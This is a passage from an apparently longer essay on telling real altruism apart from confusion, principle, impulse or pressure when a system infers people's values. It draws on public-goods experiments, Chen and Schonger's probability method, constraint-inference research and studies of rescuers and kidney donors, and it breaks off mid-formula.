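A simpler approach is to remove the other people. In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban had 20 students play in ordinary groups of four, while 32 others each played with three computers. Before each decision, the researchers told those 32 how much the computers would contribute and reminded them that their own choices couldn't change that amount.

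Players contributed 53% of their tokens with humans and 29% with computers, which suggests that confusion accounted for about half of the ordinary giving. Houser and Kurzban think their design underestimates confusion, because the computer version made the incentives easier to see. Andreoni thought his overestimated it, partly because the ranking made the game harder to follow. The designs gave similar answers despite their opposite biases, which is reassuring, although Houser and Kurzban had only five groups of humans.

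Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, found far more confusion among 845 participants in Lausanne. Participants were asked how much they would contribute if the others contributed an average of 0, 1, and so on up to 20. They gave these 21 answers once for a group of humans and once for a group of computers that chose at random. For the computer version, participants had to click a button to confirm that they understood who was in their group.

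Eighty-three percent of participants paid something when playing with computers. On average, participants paid 6.8 units with humans and 6.0 with computers, or 89% as much. With humans, 76% were conditional cooperators, meaning roughly that they paid more when the others paid more. Sixty-nine percent did the same with computers, although economists often interpret this behavior as a concern for fairness. Only 7% cooperated conditionally with humans and never paid anything with computers.

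The 7% is a strict count, because one small payment in any of the 21 answers about computers disqualified a participant. It excludes someone who would pay up to 20 units with humans but never more than 1 with computers. The 89% is harder to dismiss, because it reflects the size of every payment.

### Confused players who also care

The survey at the end of Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment, which had 616 participants, is a reason to be cautious about concluding that most people who look altruistic in these games are selfish people making a mistake. Burton-Chellew and Guérin come close to that conclusion themselves.

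They asked whether someone who wants to earn as much as possible in a single round should base their payment on what the others pay. The answer is no, and only 153 people (25%) said so. Of the 568 participants they asked about motives, 54% said they had mainly wanted to make money for themselves, and another 6% had wanted to make more than the others. But 160 people had wanted to avoid unequal outcomes, and 68 had wanted the group to earn as much as possible even at their own expense. So 228 people had an unselfish motive, and since only 153 people answered the first question correctly, at least 75 of the 228 must have misunderstood the game.

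Such people may pay computers by mistake and still want to pay humans. This fits Houser and Kurzban's results, in which payments with computers fell from 46% in the first round to 14% in the last, while payments with humans fell only from 62% to 51%. If players were equally confused in both versions, as Houser and Kurzban assume, then the part of giving that depended on human partners rose from 16 percentage points to 37. Many players apparently kept giving after they understood that it cost them money.

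If a giver misunderstood the choice, a system should treat the gift as weak evidence about their values, not as evidence that they are selfish.

### Why giving declines

Players usually pay in less as the rounds go by. Andreoni thought the decline in later rounds came from "frustrated attempts at kindness", as people who understood the game tried to cooperate and gave up when others didn't. Houser and Kurzban thought players were learning how the game worked.

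Burton-Chellew and Guérin tested these explanations by varying what people saw after each of nine rounds. Payments fell from 49% to 18% in groups that saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% in groups that saw only what the others had paid. The second decline was not significantly faster than in groups that saw nothing, which weakens the idea that people pay less over time because others disappoint them.

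The decline was faster when people were shown their own earnings as well as the others' payments than when they were shown the payments alone. Anyone who understood the game could already have worked out their earnings from the payments, so the faster decline suggests that many players didn't understand it. Some may also have understood the cost but not thought much about it until they saw their earnings.

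Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion from data on 237 published games. But *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) reports that simple learning could not produce the patterns of giving that economists attribute to conditional cooperators, and that confusion doesn't necessarily make people look more generous.

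Learning alone also can't easily explain the restart effect, in which payments that had collapsed recover after an experimenter unexpectedly announces that the game will start again. Someone who had learned that paying in loses money shouldn't forget it because of an announcement. *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas* attributes the recovery to a mixture of self-interest and irrational beliefs about the payoffs. A self-interested player might pay in early to encourage the others to do the same.

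### How many players are confused

In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that very few players misunderstood the game. They gave players extra training and required them to pass a quiz before starting. They then asked how much someone should pay in to earn the most if the rest of the group paid in 30. Only 2.5% got this wrong in one experiment and 4% in the other. Players also paid in more when playing with humans than with computers, and Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences explain most of the giving between humans.

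Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) pointed out in a published letter, *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, that 74% of players in the second experiment got a different question wrong after passing the quiz. That question, from *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016), asks whether the amount that earns a player the most depends on what the others pay. Anyone who understands the game should get both questions right. But a player could work out the best amount when the others pay 30 and still believe it would be different when they pay 60. Strømland and colleagues add that some players may think their own payment can influence what others pay in the same round.

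Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that Wang and colleagues couldn't show that the training had reduced confusion because they had no comparison group with ordinary instructions. Players also still paid substantial amounts when playing with computers.

Wang's team answered both letters. The title of their reply to Strømland and colleagues states that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. That is good advice for running an experiment, but a system that observes people's ordinary lives can't train them before they act.

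Other studies add to the disagreement. *Framing and Misperception in Public Good Experiments*, by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström, found that about 40% of 2,042 participants got a question like Wang and colleagues' wrong, although they had also answered quiz questions first. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8% of participants said they hadn't fully understood the task.

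| What people had to do | Study | Share who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Say that they had understood | *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* | 2.8% |
| Work out the best payment when the others pay 30 | Wang and colleagues | 2.5% and 4% |
| Find the best choice in two examples, after ten rounds | Andreoni | 5% |
| Answer a question like Wang and colleagues' | Fosgaard and colleagues | about 40% |
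| Say whether the best payment depends on the others | Burton-Chellew and Guérin | 75% |
| Pay nothing when playing with computers, before any practice | Burton-Chellew and Guérin | 82% |

The share of players counted as confused therefore depends heavily on how researchers check. The computer test probably fails some people who aren't confused about the payoffs. Of the 153 people who answered Burton-Chellew and Guérin's question correctly, 75 had contributed money shortly before, in a second round with computers.

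In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo et al. gave about half of 93 students in Munich an extra paragraph explaining that a player always earns the most by contributing nothing, and that the group earns the most if everyone contributes everything. Those students contributed 8.0 of their 20 units on average, compared with 9.2 for the others, and the difference was not significant. Granulo et al. concluded that confusion is unlikely to explain cooperation.

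But the experiment was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 3.8 units, two fifths of what students paid without the explanation. The extra paragraph also didn't significantly change how many control questions students answered correctly, so it may not have reduced their confusion much.

### Why someone might knowingly pay a computer

Wang and colleagues suggest that people who contribute money when playing with computers may be following social norms. Burton-Chellew and colleagues discuss a similar possibility, that people carry over cooperative habits from daily life, and mention a study in which participants who said they had treated the computers like humans also contributed more with them. They reply that people could misapply such habits just as easily in a one-off laboratory game with human strangers, so contributions in those games would not be reliable evidence of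 social preferences either. They respond similarly to the concern that some participants don't believe their partners are computers, since others may doubt that their partners are human.

That is a fair reply to economists who want to measure social preferences in a laboratory, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a particular gift was an error. Suppose a woman always contributes to a shared pot because that is what decent people do where she lives. If the other players are computers, this habit wastes her money, and she would probably agree if someone pointed it out. If they are her neighbours, contributing may be exactly what she would want to do after thinking it over.

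People may also suspect that somebody gets the computer's money. Houser and Kurzban admit that their players could have been trying to save the experimenter's budget. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* describes an experiment in which some participants learned that a machine's winnings would go to its programmer or to another participant, some learned that nobody would get them, and some received no information. An experimenter who doesn't tell participants where the money goes can't be sure that a payment to a computer is a mistake.

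Another approach keeps the human partners but varies whether contributing makes the group better off overall. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) found that conditional cooperators match other people's contributions only when it does. Someone who was merely copying the others, or had misread the rules, would have little reason to make that distinction.

### Checks to use on a costly act

These experiments suggest several checks for deciding whether a real gift was a misunderstanding.

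- **Ask what the person expects to happen.** One question is not enough, as the dispute over Wang and colleagues' quiz shows. A giver might be asked how much they will have left, how much the stranger will get, and what would happen if they ticked the other box. For the engineer who reported a faked safety test, the most useful question is who she thinks will find out that it was her. People should also have time to answer, because time pressure may itself cause confusion, as Goeschl and Lohse (2018), in *Cooperation in Public Good Games*, warn about experiments on fast and slow giving.

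- **Offer a version in which nobody benefits.** Suppose the person can keep 10 units or give them up for nothing. Someone who has mixed up the boxes should still give them up 90% of the time. The noisy-choice model predicts 25% for the careless but generous person described earlier (λ = 1, β = 0.11), and 1% for the more careful one (λ = 0.5, β = 0.44). Compared with the careless person, one pointless sacrifice makes a mix-up 3.6 times as likely as it was relative to generosity, and one refusal makes it 7.5 times less likely. The person has to know that nobody benefits. In the onion-soup study, participants didn't know that the other chef was a bot, so their sharing can't serve as this kind of check.

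- **Make the likely mistake lead to keeping the money.** If the form swaps the two boxes, someone who ticks the left one without reading will now keep the 10 units, while someone who means to give will look for the right one. A default of keeping the money catches some mistakes too, but not all. When Burton-Chellew and colleagues filled in zeros in advance, 70% of participants still changed some of them in order to pay in with computers. People who have misunderstood an offer may put real effort into acting on the misunderstanding.

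- **See what the person does after experiencing the result.** In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment, payments with computers fell from 41% before the nine rounds to between 27% and 35% afterwards, and improved most among people who had seen their earnings. A giver who stops after seeing their bank balance may have misunderstood the cost. But they may also have run out of money, or have learned that the gift did no good, so it is worth asking which.

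An experimenter can also design an offer in which the selfish choice lies in the middle, so that mistakes go in both directions. The drawback is that these mistakes can hide real kindness. Andreoni describes an earlier experiment of this kind with two versions of a game. Players' choices in each version did not differ significantly from what selfish players would do, but they differed between the versions as expected of altruistic players.

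### From small change to a kidney

In the Lausanne experiments, 20 units were worth between 0.5 and 1 Swiss franc, and most of the players were students under 26 who had just read dry instructions for an unfamiliar game. Burton-Chellew and Guérin say that larger stakes have generally made little difference in such experiments, but none has involved stakes comparable to donating a kidney.

A kidney donor has often had months to think, and has discussed the operation with doctors whose job includes checking that the donor understands it. It would be absurd to start by assuming that 83% of donors are confused just because 83% of participants paid in when playing with computers. The whistleblowers who raised their concerns more than twice also had time to notice if they had misunderstood what they were doing.

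The checks are still useful. Nobody can stage a kidney donation without a recipient, but a doctor can ask whether the donor would go ahead if the recipient had already found another kidney. A donor who says yes may have misunderstood the question, or may want something other than to help that person.

Many players needed to see their earnings several times before they stopped making mistakes, but a donor gives a kidney only once, with no practice rounds. Donors are also likely to be wrong about different things than the players were. A donor may be able to explain what the surgeon will do and still not know how they will pay the rent while they recover.

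## Check whether the person was following a principle

A kidney donor who can explain the operation, its risks and what they're giving up probably hasn't misunderstood the choice. But even a fully understood choice can look like an error if the person was following a principle and the model scores only outcomes.

Suppose a man has promised to pass any windfall on to a stranger. He gives up 10 units when the stranger gets 30, and does the same when the stranger gets only 5. Then someone offers him 100 units to skip the second gift, and he refuses.

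If the model includes only his money and the stranger's, the second gift implies an altruism weight (λ) of at least 2. The refusal implies at least 22, because he turned down 110 units so that the stranger could have 5. Someone with a weight of 22 would give strangers nearly everything he owned, which this man doesn't do. The model can fit his whole record only by lowering β, which means treating him as someone who chooses badly.

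He might even refuse a trade that benefits everyone. If he would still make the gift when skipping it would get the stranger 300 units, no positive altruism weight can explain the refusal. Sen would call his motive commitment, but a model that doesn't include commitment will classify the refusal as a mistake.

### Changing the chance that a decision counts

Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, found a way to detect principles from choices alone. Their method has four steps:

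1. Ask people how much of a sum they want to donate.
2. Tell them the probability that their decision will take effect. If it doesn't, a fixed amount goes to the recipient whatever they chose, and nobody ever learns what that was.
3. Give different people different probabilities.
4. Check whether donations change with the probability.

Someone who cares only about outcomes should choose the same donation however likely the choice is to take effect, because a lower probability shrinks the expected costs and benefits of giving by the same proportion. Someone who puts duty strictly first should also choose the same donation. But someone who weighs duty against outcomes may choose a larger donation as the probability falls, because they can still do what they think is right and are less likely to have to pay for it.

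Suppose Dan can keep 10 units or give them up so that a stranger gets 30, and his altruism weight is 0.2. Giving is worth 6 to him and keeping is worth 10, so he loses 4 if a decision to give takes effect. He also gets 1 unit of reward from having chosen to give, whatever happens next. If the decision takes effect with probability π, giving beats keeping by

1 − 4π

Dan therefore gives when π is below one quarter and keeps the money when it is higher. Without the extra 1, he would always keep the money. If his altruism weight were 0.5, he would always give, with or without the extra 1, so a constant choice doesn't show that someone has no principles.

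The method assumes first-order stochastic dominance, which roughly means that replacing one possible result of a gamble with a result the person likes better never makes the gamble worse for them. *Supplementary Materials for Social preferences or sacred values?* (2022) uses this assumption in a short proof. If someone who cares only about outcomes gives when π is 0.9, they must like the result of giving at least as much as the result of keeping, because otherwise switching to keeping would have improved the gamble. That ranking doesn't depend on π, so giving is still at least as good as keeping when π is 0.1.

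This is a weaker assumption than maximising expected reward, and it holds in several theories that allow for common oddities in how people treat risk. But some concerns for fairness violate it. For example, a donor might want the recipient to get 5 francs on average. If the decision has a 50% chance of taking effect and the recipient otherwise gets nothing, the donor has to give 10 francs. If the recipient otherwise gets 20 francs, the average is already 10 and the donor can give nothing. Chen and Schonger therefore varied this fixed amount as well as the probability.

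### Envelopes and a shredder

In a laboratory experiment in Zurich, 264 people decided how much of a sum, usually 20 Swiss francs, to donate to Doctors Without Borders, and sealed their decisions in envelopes. A wheel with 16 numbers then determined which envelopes the researchers would open and which they would shred unread. Each decision had either a 3 in 16 or a 15 in 16 chance of taking effect.

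In the 71 envelopes the researchers opened, people had given 25% on average when their decisions were likely to count and 38% when they were unlikely to count. Giving was higher in the unlikely group whether the charity would otherwise get nothing (40% versus 28%) or everything (34% versus 20%). In the second case, a donor aiming for a particular average would have given less when the decision was unlikely to count, so that kind of fairness doesn't explain the result.

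The evidence is suggestive but not strong. With so few envelopes, the difference in average donations was significant only at the 10% level, though a test of the medians gave p = 0.04.

Chen and Schonger also ran a larger experiment online, in which 902 people could share 50 cents with the Red Cross. On average, people donated 18% of the money when their decision was certain to count and 27%, or about 4.5 cents more, when it had only a 1% chance of counting.

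Nobody shredded anything online, so the researchers saw every choice. Chen and Schonger suggest that this might weaken the effect, but I think being observed could also produce it. Someone who wants to look generous to a researcher can do so almost for free when there is a 99% chance they won't have to pay.

The shredder solves that problem but leaves a similar one, because people remember what they wrote. A person might give more at low probabilities to think well of themselves cheaply. Chen and Schonger distinguish this motive from duty, but both would lead to the same choices in the experiment.

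The results also concern groups, not individuals. Each participant saw only one probability, because people who see two may feel they are supposed to answer differently. The experiments can therefore suggest that some people weigh duty against outcomes, but can't show whether a particular donor does.

### Were the unlikely choices careless?

People may not think about a decision that probably won't count. They might then fall back on a simple rule such as giving half, which would raise the average donation even if nobody was following a principle.

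Chen and Schonger found that people in the laboratory spent roughly the same time on the donation whatever its chance of taking effect, and those who took longer didn't give less. Online, people whose decision was certain to count spent less time than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if people took less care over decisions that might not count. But the online measurement covers a whole session, which lasted about 21 minutes on average and included copying out three paragraphs of text, so a few seconds of extra thought about 50 cents would hardly show up.

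People can also choose more randomly when less is at stake, even if they spend just as long deciding. The noisy-choice model predicts this if it scores options by their expected reward. Under that model, a selfish person who gives by mistake 10% of the time when the decision is certain to count would do so about 40% of the time when it has a 3 in 16 chance of counting. The rise in giving in the laboratory could therefore be partly noise.

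The online results are harder to explain this way. When a decision has a 1% chance of counting, the same model predicts nearly random choices, which would mean giving away about half, but participants gave 27%. A designer could run a sharper test on someone who usually gives. If they give 90% of the time when the decision is certain to count, noise alone would reduce this to about 60% when the chance of counting is 3 in 16, while a sense of duty would not reduce it.

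### How a model can represent a principle

A designer can represent a principle as a reward for the act itself, as Dan's extra 1 does. If this reward is D, giving beats keeping by λb − c + D, where b is what the stranger gets and c is what the giver loses. D doesn't depend on what happens to the stranger, but a large enough loss to the giver will outweigh it. The reward can also depend on how much the person gives. Chen and Schonger fitted a model in which duty prescribes giving a particular share, and a share of about 25% best explained the online donations.

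A principle can also be a constraint, which rules out some actions. The model then finds the best of the remaining actions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hard constraints, which allow no violations, from soft ones, which allow some as long as the average stays below a limit. "Never lie" is a hard constraint, and "hardly ever lie" is a soft one.

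The remaining possibility is that the person gives the principle strict priority, comparing the options by it first and considering everything else only to break ties. Chen and Schonger define a pure sense of duty this way, partly because outsiders can't observe a person's inner limits as they can observe a budget. When every option might violate the principle, a person with a strict priority picks the one least likely to do so, whereas a hard constraint would rule them all out.

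No single reward number can represent a strict priority. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, explain that if an outcome is infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any ordinary gain. A large penalty only approximates this. If breaking a promise carries a penalty of 1,000,000 units, a one-in-a-million chance of breaking it carries an expected penalty of 1 unit, and someone maximizing expected reward would accept that chance in return for 10 units. Shakerinava and colleagues show that representing a strict priority requires a second number, which is used only when two options tie on the first.

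Few people hold their principles that strictly. An assistant that gave promise-keeping strict priority might spend all of someone's savings to slightly reduce their chance of being late to meet a friend. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) avoids this by adding thresholds. If two options differ by less than the threshold on the most important consideration, the person is likely to decide by the next one. The method infers the considerations, their order and the thresholds from people's choices, and it allows those choices to be somewhat inconsistent.

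### Raise the cost tenfold

These ways of representing a principle can explain the same gift but predict different future ones. Liu and colleagues describe a traveller who could earn 10 by going through a certain place but always takes another route that earns 9. The place might be off limits, or going there might carry a penalty of slightly more than 1. If the other route becomes less rewarding, a traveller who faces only the penalty may start going through the place.

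*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this difference in four small simulated mazes. The researchers inferred either penalties or constraints from an expert who avoided certain squares, then raised the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15. Software that used the penalties now entered the forbidden squares, while software that used the constraints learned to avoid them. The new mazes also had more random movement, so the higher reward may not explain the whole difference. The software could, however, learn penalties from less data than constraints.

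The same test works for the choice between keeping 10 units and giving a stranger 30. The table shows what different people would do if the cost rose tenfold, assuming they make no random slips.

| Explanation | Lose 10, stranger gets 30 | Lose 100, stranger gets 30 | Lose 100, stranger gets 300 | Lose 10, stranger gets 30, boxes swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the stranger (λ = 0.5) | Gives | Keeps | Gives | Gives |
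| Values the act of giving (D = 15) | Gives | Keeps | Keeps | Gives |
| Has a strict rule to give | Gives | Gives | Gives | Gives |
| Wants the money but has mixed up the boxes | Gives | Gives | Gives | Keeps |

Raising only the cost of giving shows whether people weigh that cost. Raising the stranger's gain as well distinguishes concern for the stranger from a fixed value on giving. Neither change distinguishes the rule-follower from the person who mixed up the boxes on the form, but swapping the boxes does.

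Someone who still gives when the cost is 100 may be following an absolute rule, or they may value the act at more than 100 and would keep the money if the cost were 1,000. No finite test can rule out the second explanation, but the difference may not matter if the person will never face a cost that high.

It would be unethical to multiply a whistleblower's losses by ten to see what she does, so a designer may have to ask her what she would do. Chen and Schonger's results suggest that her answer will make her seem more principled than she is, because people were more generous when their decisions were less likely to count. Ordinary experiments may have the same problem. Andreoni and Miller, for example, paid out only one of each student's decisions, which may have made the students look more generous than if they had made a single decision that was certain to count.

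### Inferring a rule from what people never do

A system can also look for principles in the options that people never take. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for this:

1. Start with a reward function and a list of possible constraints.
2. Predict what the person would do if none of the constraints applied.
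3. Find the constraint that rules out the most of this predicted behaviour without ruling out anything the person actually did.
4. Add it to the model and update the prediction.
5. Repeat until another constraint would barely improve the fit.

Suppose an engineer is paid 10 units of money whenever she signs off a safety test that nobody has run, and nothing if she refuses. A model that counts only money predicts that she will sign nine times in ten. If she refuses ten times in a row, the model gives her behaviour a probability of one in ten billion. Adding the constraint "never sign for a test that nobody has run" raises the probability to 1.

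The method risks overfitting. If it could add any constraint, the best fit would be to forbid everything the person hadn't done. Scobee and Sastry limit this by adding small constraints one at a time and stopping early. They tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. It correctly marked the middle as blocked, but it also marked three places that weren't blocked.

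Scobee and Sastry had a baseline because they had first watched people cross the same floor without the obstacle. We rarely have one for moral principles, because we can't observe how the engineer acted before she held hers. If the reward function leaves out something she cares about, the method may also mistake that for a rule. For example, if the reward function counts only money, a generous person will seem to be following a rule against keeping it.

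The method rejects any constraint that the person has ever violated, so one lapse is enough to hide a real principle. If the engineer signed for a missing test once, early in her career, the method can't infer that she now has a rule against it. Scobee and Sastry say that relaxing this requirement would be useful.

Learning from several people can help separate shared rules from personal tastes. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, simulated travellers who preferred grass and travellers who preferred rocks, none of whom could enter water. From ten journeys of each kind, their method correctly inferred that water was forbidden, but it also inferred that some ordinary squares were forbidden because nobody had happened to visit them. Similarly, if nobody has ever offered someone a bribe, we learn little about their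 principles from the fact that they have never taken one. The method would also miss a personal principle, because it considers only constraints that nobody in the data has broken.

An inferred rule may also be broader than the real one. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) explains that these methods tend to recover both failures and, roughly, the situations from which failure has become unavoidable, and that the result depends on the system that produced the data. The engineer might refuse to join any project whose manager would force her to sign false reports. A system could infer that she objects to the projects, when she would happily join them under a different manager.

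### Refused trades

Psychologists use the term "sacred values" for values that people refuse to trade for money or convenience. A better offer can make such a refusal firmer. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments with Israeli and Palestinian participants. Among those who regarded the disputed issue as sacred, offering material incentives for a compromise increased violent opposition to it. Opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic concession over one of its own sacred values.

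How someone responds to a larger offer can help distinguish a principle from a misunderstanding. Someone who refused 100 units because they misread the offer should accept once they understand it, and be more willing to accept 1,000. But someone who takes the offer as an insult may understand it perfectly and object more strongly as the sum rises.

But people sometimes compromise on values they describe as absolute. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people react with outrage to trading a sacred value for money, yet often go along with the trade when someone describes it as routine or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. The person's stated rule may therefore be stricter than the one they act on.

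The personal burden of acting on a principle can matter too. Chen and Schonger discuss a study by Bergstrom and colleagues in which members of ethnic groups whose donors were more likely to be asked to donate bone marrow were less likely to join the registry. This fits a sense of duty that weakens as having to donate becomes more likely, although the groups may have differed in other ways.

A designer should hesitate to treat "I would never" as a hard constraint. The statement is good evidence that the act matters to the person for its own sake, but much weaker evidence that no consequence could change their mind.

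### When a rigid choice is still a mistake

A person who acts the same way however much they stand to lose isn't making an error if their principle requires it. A promise kept only when convenient is worth little to the people who rely on it. If the man with the windfall values keeping his word for its own sake, he isn't making a mistake when he turns down 100 units to break it.

He can still misapply his own rule. Suppose the stranger had released him from the promise the day before, in a message he hadn't read. His rule was to keep promises that still bind him, and this one didn't, so giving up the 10 units was an error by his own standard. The engineer could make a similar mistake if she refused to sign a form because she thought it certified a test, when it only confirmed that she had received the results.

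A useful check is to change the facts the rule depends on. A person following a rule may ignore how much they lose by following it, but should care whether the promise still holds or whether anyone ran the test. If the man would still hand over the money after reading the message, the promise doesn't explain the gift. He may care about the stranger, be following a different rule from the one the system inferred, or be acting out of habit.

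When a person follows a rule as a means to a goal, following it can still be an error if it doesn't serve that goal. Suppose a woman always gives to street collectors because she believes this is the best way to help people in need. If a collector is a fraud, the gift fails by her own standard, even though she followed her rule. But if she gives because she thinks it is wrong in itself to turn away someone who asks for help, the same gift may be what her principle requires.

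People can also disagree about how far a rule extends. Chen and Schonger begin with Immanuel Kant's example of a murderer who comes to your door and asks whether your friend is hiding inside. Kant held that you must not lie, even then. Most people who say that lying is wrong would make an exception, so if one of them panicked and told the murderer the truth, they would have misapplied their own rule. Kant could give the same answer without making a mistake, because he took the rule to cover this case.

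## Check for impulse, social pressure and self-neglect

Someone can understand an offer, apply their own principles correctly and still give for reasons that have little to do with what they value. They may have acted before weighing the gift against anything else. They may have found it too awkward to refuse, or thought their own interests mattered so little that they hardly noticed what they were giving up.

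Suppose four people each give up 10 units so that a stranger gets 30. Their reasons for giving differ, so they should behave differently in other circumstances.

| Why the person gave | If they decide again a week later, alone | If they could avoid the request unnoticed | Do they think they were entitled to keep the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the stranger | Gives | Doesn't avoid it | Yes |
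| Acted on impulse | Keeps | Avoids it only if they foresee the impulse | Yes |
| Gave way to pressure | Keeps | Avoids it | Yes |
| Neglects their own needs | Gives | Doesn't avoid it | No |

These predictions are rough. A man who has promised his windfall to the stranger will also say that he isn't entitled to keep it, so the last column is useful only after checking for promises and rules.

### Ten seconds to decide

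If generosity is often an impulse, people should give more when they have to hurry. *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reported ten studies using economic games, in which people who decided faster tended to cooperate more. In one, students in groups of four played a public-goods game in which the experimenters doubled the pot. Some had to decide within ten seconds, while others had to wait at least that long. Among those who obeyed the time limits, the hurried students paid in 15 percentage points more.

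Rand and colleagues later explained this with the social heuristics hypothesis. Cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, so they make a habit of it. They carry the habit into one-off games with strangers, where it doesn't benefit them, and drop it if they stop to think. If that is right, many quick gifts are habits applied in the wrong situation.

A large replication by Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, did not reproduce the result. It combined new data from 21 laboratories and 3,596 participants. The hurried participants contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the others, a difference well within chance. But when the researchers dropped everyone who had broken the time limits, as the original study did, the hurried participants contributed 10 percentage points more.

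That gap probably comes from excluding participants who didn't follow the timing instructions. About two thirds of the hurried participants missed the deadline, while under 8% of the others failed to wait. Suppose a third of people are quick and contribute 60%, and the rest are slow and contribute 45%, whatever their instructions. Only the quick third meet the deadline, so the hurried participants who remain average 60%. Almost everyone in the other group waits, so that group averages 50%. The experimenter finds a ten-point difference even though the deadline didn't affect how much anyone contributed.

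*Altruism, fast and slow* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2020) pooled 60 experiments on simple giving, with more than 12,000 people in total. Researchers used deadlines, memory tasks and other methods to make people rely more on intuition. Giving fell in 57% of the experiments and rose in 43%. The average effect was a fall of 0.015 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

An average effect of zero could hide opposite effects in different people, so Fromell and colleagues ran another experiment. They reasoned that if intuition and deliberation disagree about giving, choosing between generosity and self-interest should use up willpower, whichever is intuitive. They found no evidence that it did.

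The dispute isn't entirely over. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) lists several experiments in which time pressure increased cooperation and two in which it reduced cooperation, including one by Goeschl and Lohse. *Is intuition really cooperative* argues that missed deadlines and misunderstanding of the game made earlier tests hard to interpret, and reports improved tests that support the social heuristics hypothesis. But when researchers pool experiments on cooperation, the average effect comes largely from a few in which experimenters told people to follow their feelings, and participants may infer from that instruction which answer the experimenter wants.

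So a system shouldn't count a gift as an error just because the person made it quickly. But these experiments don't show that impulsive giving is rare. Waiting ten seconds in front of the same screen is a weak test for someone who won't feel the loss until the rent is due. A better test is to let the person decide again days later, when the stranger is out of sight.

### Quick because the choice was easy

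People also decide quickly when they have a strong preference. For someone with an altruism weight (λ) of 1, giving scores 30 and keeping scores 10, so the choice is easy. Someone who cares less, with a weight of 0.35, has to compare 10.5 with 10 and may take much longer to decide to give.

Response times could test this. If the stranger would get only 12, the person with a weight of 1 faces a close choice and should slow down. Someone who gives on impulse whenever a stranger asks should decide about as quickly as before.

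*When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive* (D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues, 2026) found that the link between speed and generosity depends on the person. In the study, 652 people chose among three ways of dividing 96 points between themselves and three others. The most generous division cost the chooser 6 points, or €0.18. Among people who habitually see things from others' point of view, those who took longer to choose were modestly less generous. Among people who rarely do so, slower choosers seemed slightly more generous, but that could easily be chance.

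D'Ecclesiis and colleagues suggest that people who readily imagine others' situations consider the others' needs first and then the cost to themselves, while other people may start with the cost. The evidence is only correlational, and the stakes were tiny. But if this is right, thinking longer brings in whatever someone hadn't yet considered, whether their own rent or a stranger's needs, so it doesn't reliably uncover what they really value.

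### Rescuers who didn't stop to think

Rand and Epstein (2014) studied much greater sacrifices in *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*. They collected press interviews with 51 people who had received a Carnegie Medal for risking their lives to save someone. Online participants then rated how the rescuers described their decisions, from 1 (fast and intuitive) to 7 (slow and reasoned). The average was 2.6, compared with 6.2 for other people's statements about decisions they had carefully thought through.

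Rescuers often have no time to deliberate, so Rand and Epstein asked a separate group to estimate how long each one had. In 36 of the 51 cases, the typical estimate was at least a minute. Rescuers with more time didn't describe their decisions as significantly more deliberate.

The interviews are weak evidence of what the rescuers were thinking. Newspapers chose whom to quote, memories of frightening events can be unreliable, and rescuers may tell a reporter "I didn't think" out of modesty. Still, the statements describe more than impulse. Kermit Kubitz, who was stabbed while protecting a girl in a bakery, called his act "just instinct". But he also remembered noticing the danger ("this guy could kill me, too"), and he stated a principle, that he would do the same for anyone's daughter, as he would expect them to do for his.

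A fast act can express a settled value if the person did the thinking earlier. *Situational awareness and situational heroism* discusses testimony from men who confronted the attacker at London Bridge in 2019. One of them, Frost, grew up in South Africa under apartheid and taught himself to "override" his "fear factor when someone else is in need". By the time of the attack, he had already decided that strangers were worth a risk, but an observer who saw only those few seconds would miss his years of practice.

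Frost admits that this habit has sometimes got him into trouble. A trained response can misfire, for example if someone rushes to break up a fight that turns out to be a rehearsal. Misreading the situation wouldn't show that the person doesn't value protecting people.

### People who gave a kidney to a stranger

Nobody can donate a kidney on a split-second impulse, but an observer may still suspect that the donor acted on a passing enthusiasm. If so, the donor's other decisions about strangers should resemble most people's.

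In 2017, Kruti Vekaria and colleagues compared 21 people who had given a kidney to a stranger with 39 who hadn't. According to Georgetown University (2017), where the research took place, participants imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them, then chose between keeping money and giving some of it up for people at different places on the list. Donors would sacrifice as much for the hundredth person as the others would for the twentieth. They valued strangers' welfare more than the others did, though they felt no closer to strangers.

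Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns*, extended the work to 347 people, including donors of kidneys, livers and bone marrow, aid workers and 27 Carnegie medallists, along with 207 controls. A subset of them made the same kind of choices about money. Rhoads and colleagues fitted this formula:

v = V / (1 + kN)

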